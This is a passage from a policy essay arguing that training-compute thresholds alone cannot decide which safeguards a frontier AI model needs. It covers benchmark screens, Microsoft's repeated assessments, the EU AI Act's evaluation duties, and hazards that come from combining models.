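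A cheap benchmark screen could widen the first stage. Every provider of a model above 10^23 FLOP would have to report the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and MATH before release. Most providers already run MMLU-Pro, according to Hobbhahn and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B would both have met the proposal's minimum scores and gone on to further tests. At least 324 models were above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and even at the $1,000 limit for each benchmark, running all three on those models would have cost less than $1 million. The screen would still miss models with one narrow dangerous skill, and it would give no warning before training. Without careful instructions for running the benchmarks, it would also exempt models like DeepSeek-R1 from further tests.

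Microsoft already combines compute with other signals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Microsoft uses pre-training compute and developers' aim of reaching leading capabilities to select models for a preliminary assessment. It runs this assessment during pre-training, after pre-training and again before deployment. Models that show leading capabilities get a deeper assessment, which Microsoft repeats at least every six months because people keep finding ways to improve finished models. A regulator can't easily know what a company's engineers expect from a model, but it could copy the repeated tests.

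The AI Act follows much of this design. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must evaluate them, and the results help determine which safeguards are needed. If the results are alarming, the Commission can restrict access to the model, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The main difference is that a provider whose tests find nothing concerning must still meet all the duties for models with systemic risk until it wins an exemption.

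### Why an operation count cannot set a safety level

Compute alone can't determine which safeguards a model needs, because different hazards call for different safeguards and an operation count doesn't show which hazard a model poses. A regulator that skipped the tests and required basic safeguards above 10^25 FLOP, stricter ones above 10^26 and so on could therefore require the wrong ones.

Two models could each be trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, one on data rich in hacking examples and the other on data rich in biology lab manuals. The first may need limits on who can use its hacking skills, and the second may need filters on biological questions. Grading them by compute would give both the same safeguards, which would be too strict in one field and possibly too weak in the other.

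Separate thresholds for specialised models would help only a little. President Biden's order had one for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and Koessler doubt that such thresholds work well. There is little research on how these models improve with compute, and data quality matters much more for specialised biological tools than for general-purpose models. The biological tools also take about a hundredth as much compute to train, which means many laboratories could exceed any useful threshold.

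A general benchmark score has the same limitation. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that programming tests would not help measure biological abilities, and none of their six benchmarks is about weapons. A companion study from the Joint Research Centre (2025) concludes that classifying models accurately will take robust, standardised safety benchmarks, and that policymakers should encourage people to create them. Until those exist, a regulator that wants graded levels will need specialists to test for each hazard separately.

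Even grading a model separately for each hazard could miss a danger that comes from using two models together. In an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, a company has a powerful agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a much weaker model with some of that knowledge. Testing each model alone might reveal little cause for concern, but someone with access to both could have the agent act on information from the weaker model.
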